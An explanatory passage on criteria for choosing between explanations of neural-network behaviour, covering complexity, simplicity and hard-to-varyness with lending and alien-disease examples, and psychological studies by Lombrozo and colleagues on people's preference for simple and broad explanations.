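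Ranking explanations by complexity can give a different result from both. A table of all 14,400 answers to the rearrangement task is very long, but it has low complexity because a short program can generate it. No general procedure can find the shortest program for every explanation, so researchers have to estimate complexity.

The virtues also conflict with one another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and hard-to-varyness the most important for choosing between valid explanations, but leave researchers to weigh them according to their purpose. When accuracy and simplicity conflict, they recommend looking for explanations that no rival beats on both, which eliminates some candidates but usually leaves several.

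The formula for hard-to-varyness trades one bit of complexity for one bit of accuracy, but which explanation it favours still depends on the number of observations. Suppose one lending applicant in 100 gets a loan only because of a guarantor. An explanation that ignores guarantors can give its prediction a 99% probability each time, which loses about 8 bits of accuracy per 100 decisions. If a clause about guarantors takes 20 bits to state, it isn't worth adding for 100 decisions, but it is for 1,000, where it gains about 81 bits of accuracy, even though an applicant with a guarantor needs the clause in both cases.

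### People's preference for simple and broad explanations

Psychologists have found that people prefer simple explanations even when the evidence favours more complicated ones. In *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (2007), Tania Lombrozo asked participants to diagnose an alien whose two symptoms came either from one disease or from two separate diseases. Participants preferred the single disease when the two explanations were equally probable, and needed disproportionately strong evidence to prefer two. Some who chose an unlikely single disease also overestimated how common it was. People could overcome the preference when the figures clearly favoured two diseases.

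The simpler explanation can be the less likely one. Suppose an alien has two symptoms, which could come from one disease that causes both or from two diseases that each cause one. If 10 of 750 aliens have the single disease, and each of the other two independently affects 150, then about 750 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 30 aliens have both of the others. An alien with both symptoms is therefore about three times as likely to have the two diseases as the single one.

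In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017), Michael Pacer and Tania Lombrozo found that people prefer explanations with fewer unexplained causes, not fewer causes overall. An explanation in which one disease leads to a second, which causes a symptom, counts as simple by this measure because only the first disease is unexplained.

A preference for broad explanations can help or hinder learning. Lombrozo and Joseph Williams found that people who had to explain why items belonged to a category were more likely to discover a subtle rule that covered all of them. But in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder found that explaining made people learn worse when the patterns had exceptions, because they kept looking for a rule that covered everything.

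Researchers who study networks may make the same mistakes, although these experiments were not about AI. Someone who finds that the threshold of 10 explains nearly all of the lender's decisions may stop looking before learning about guarantors. They could guard against this by testing the rule on unusual applicants, including people with low scores whom the lender approved.
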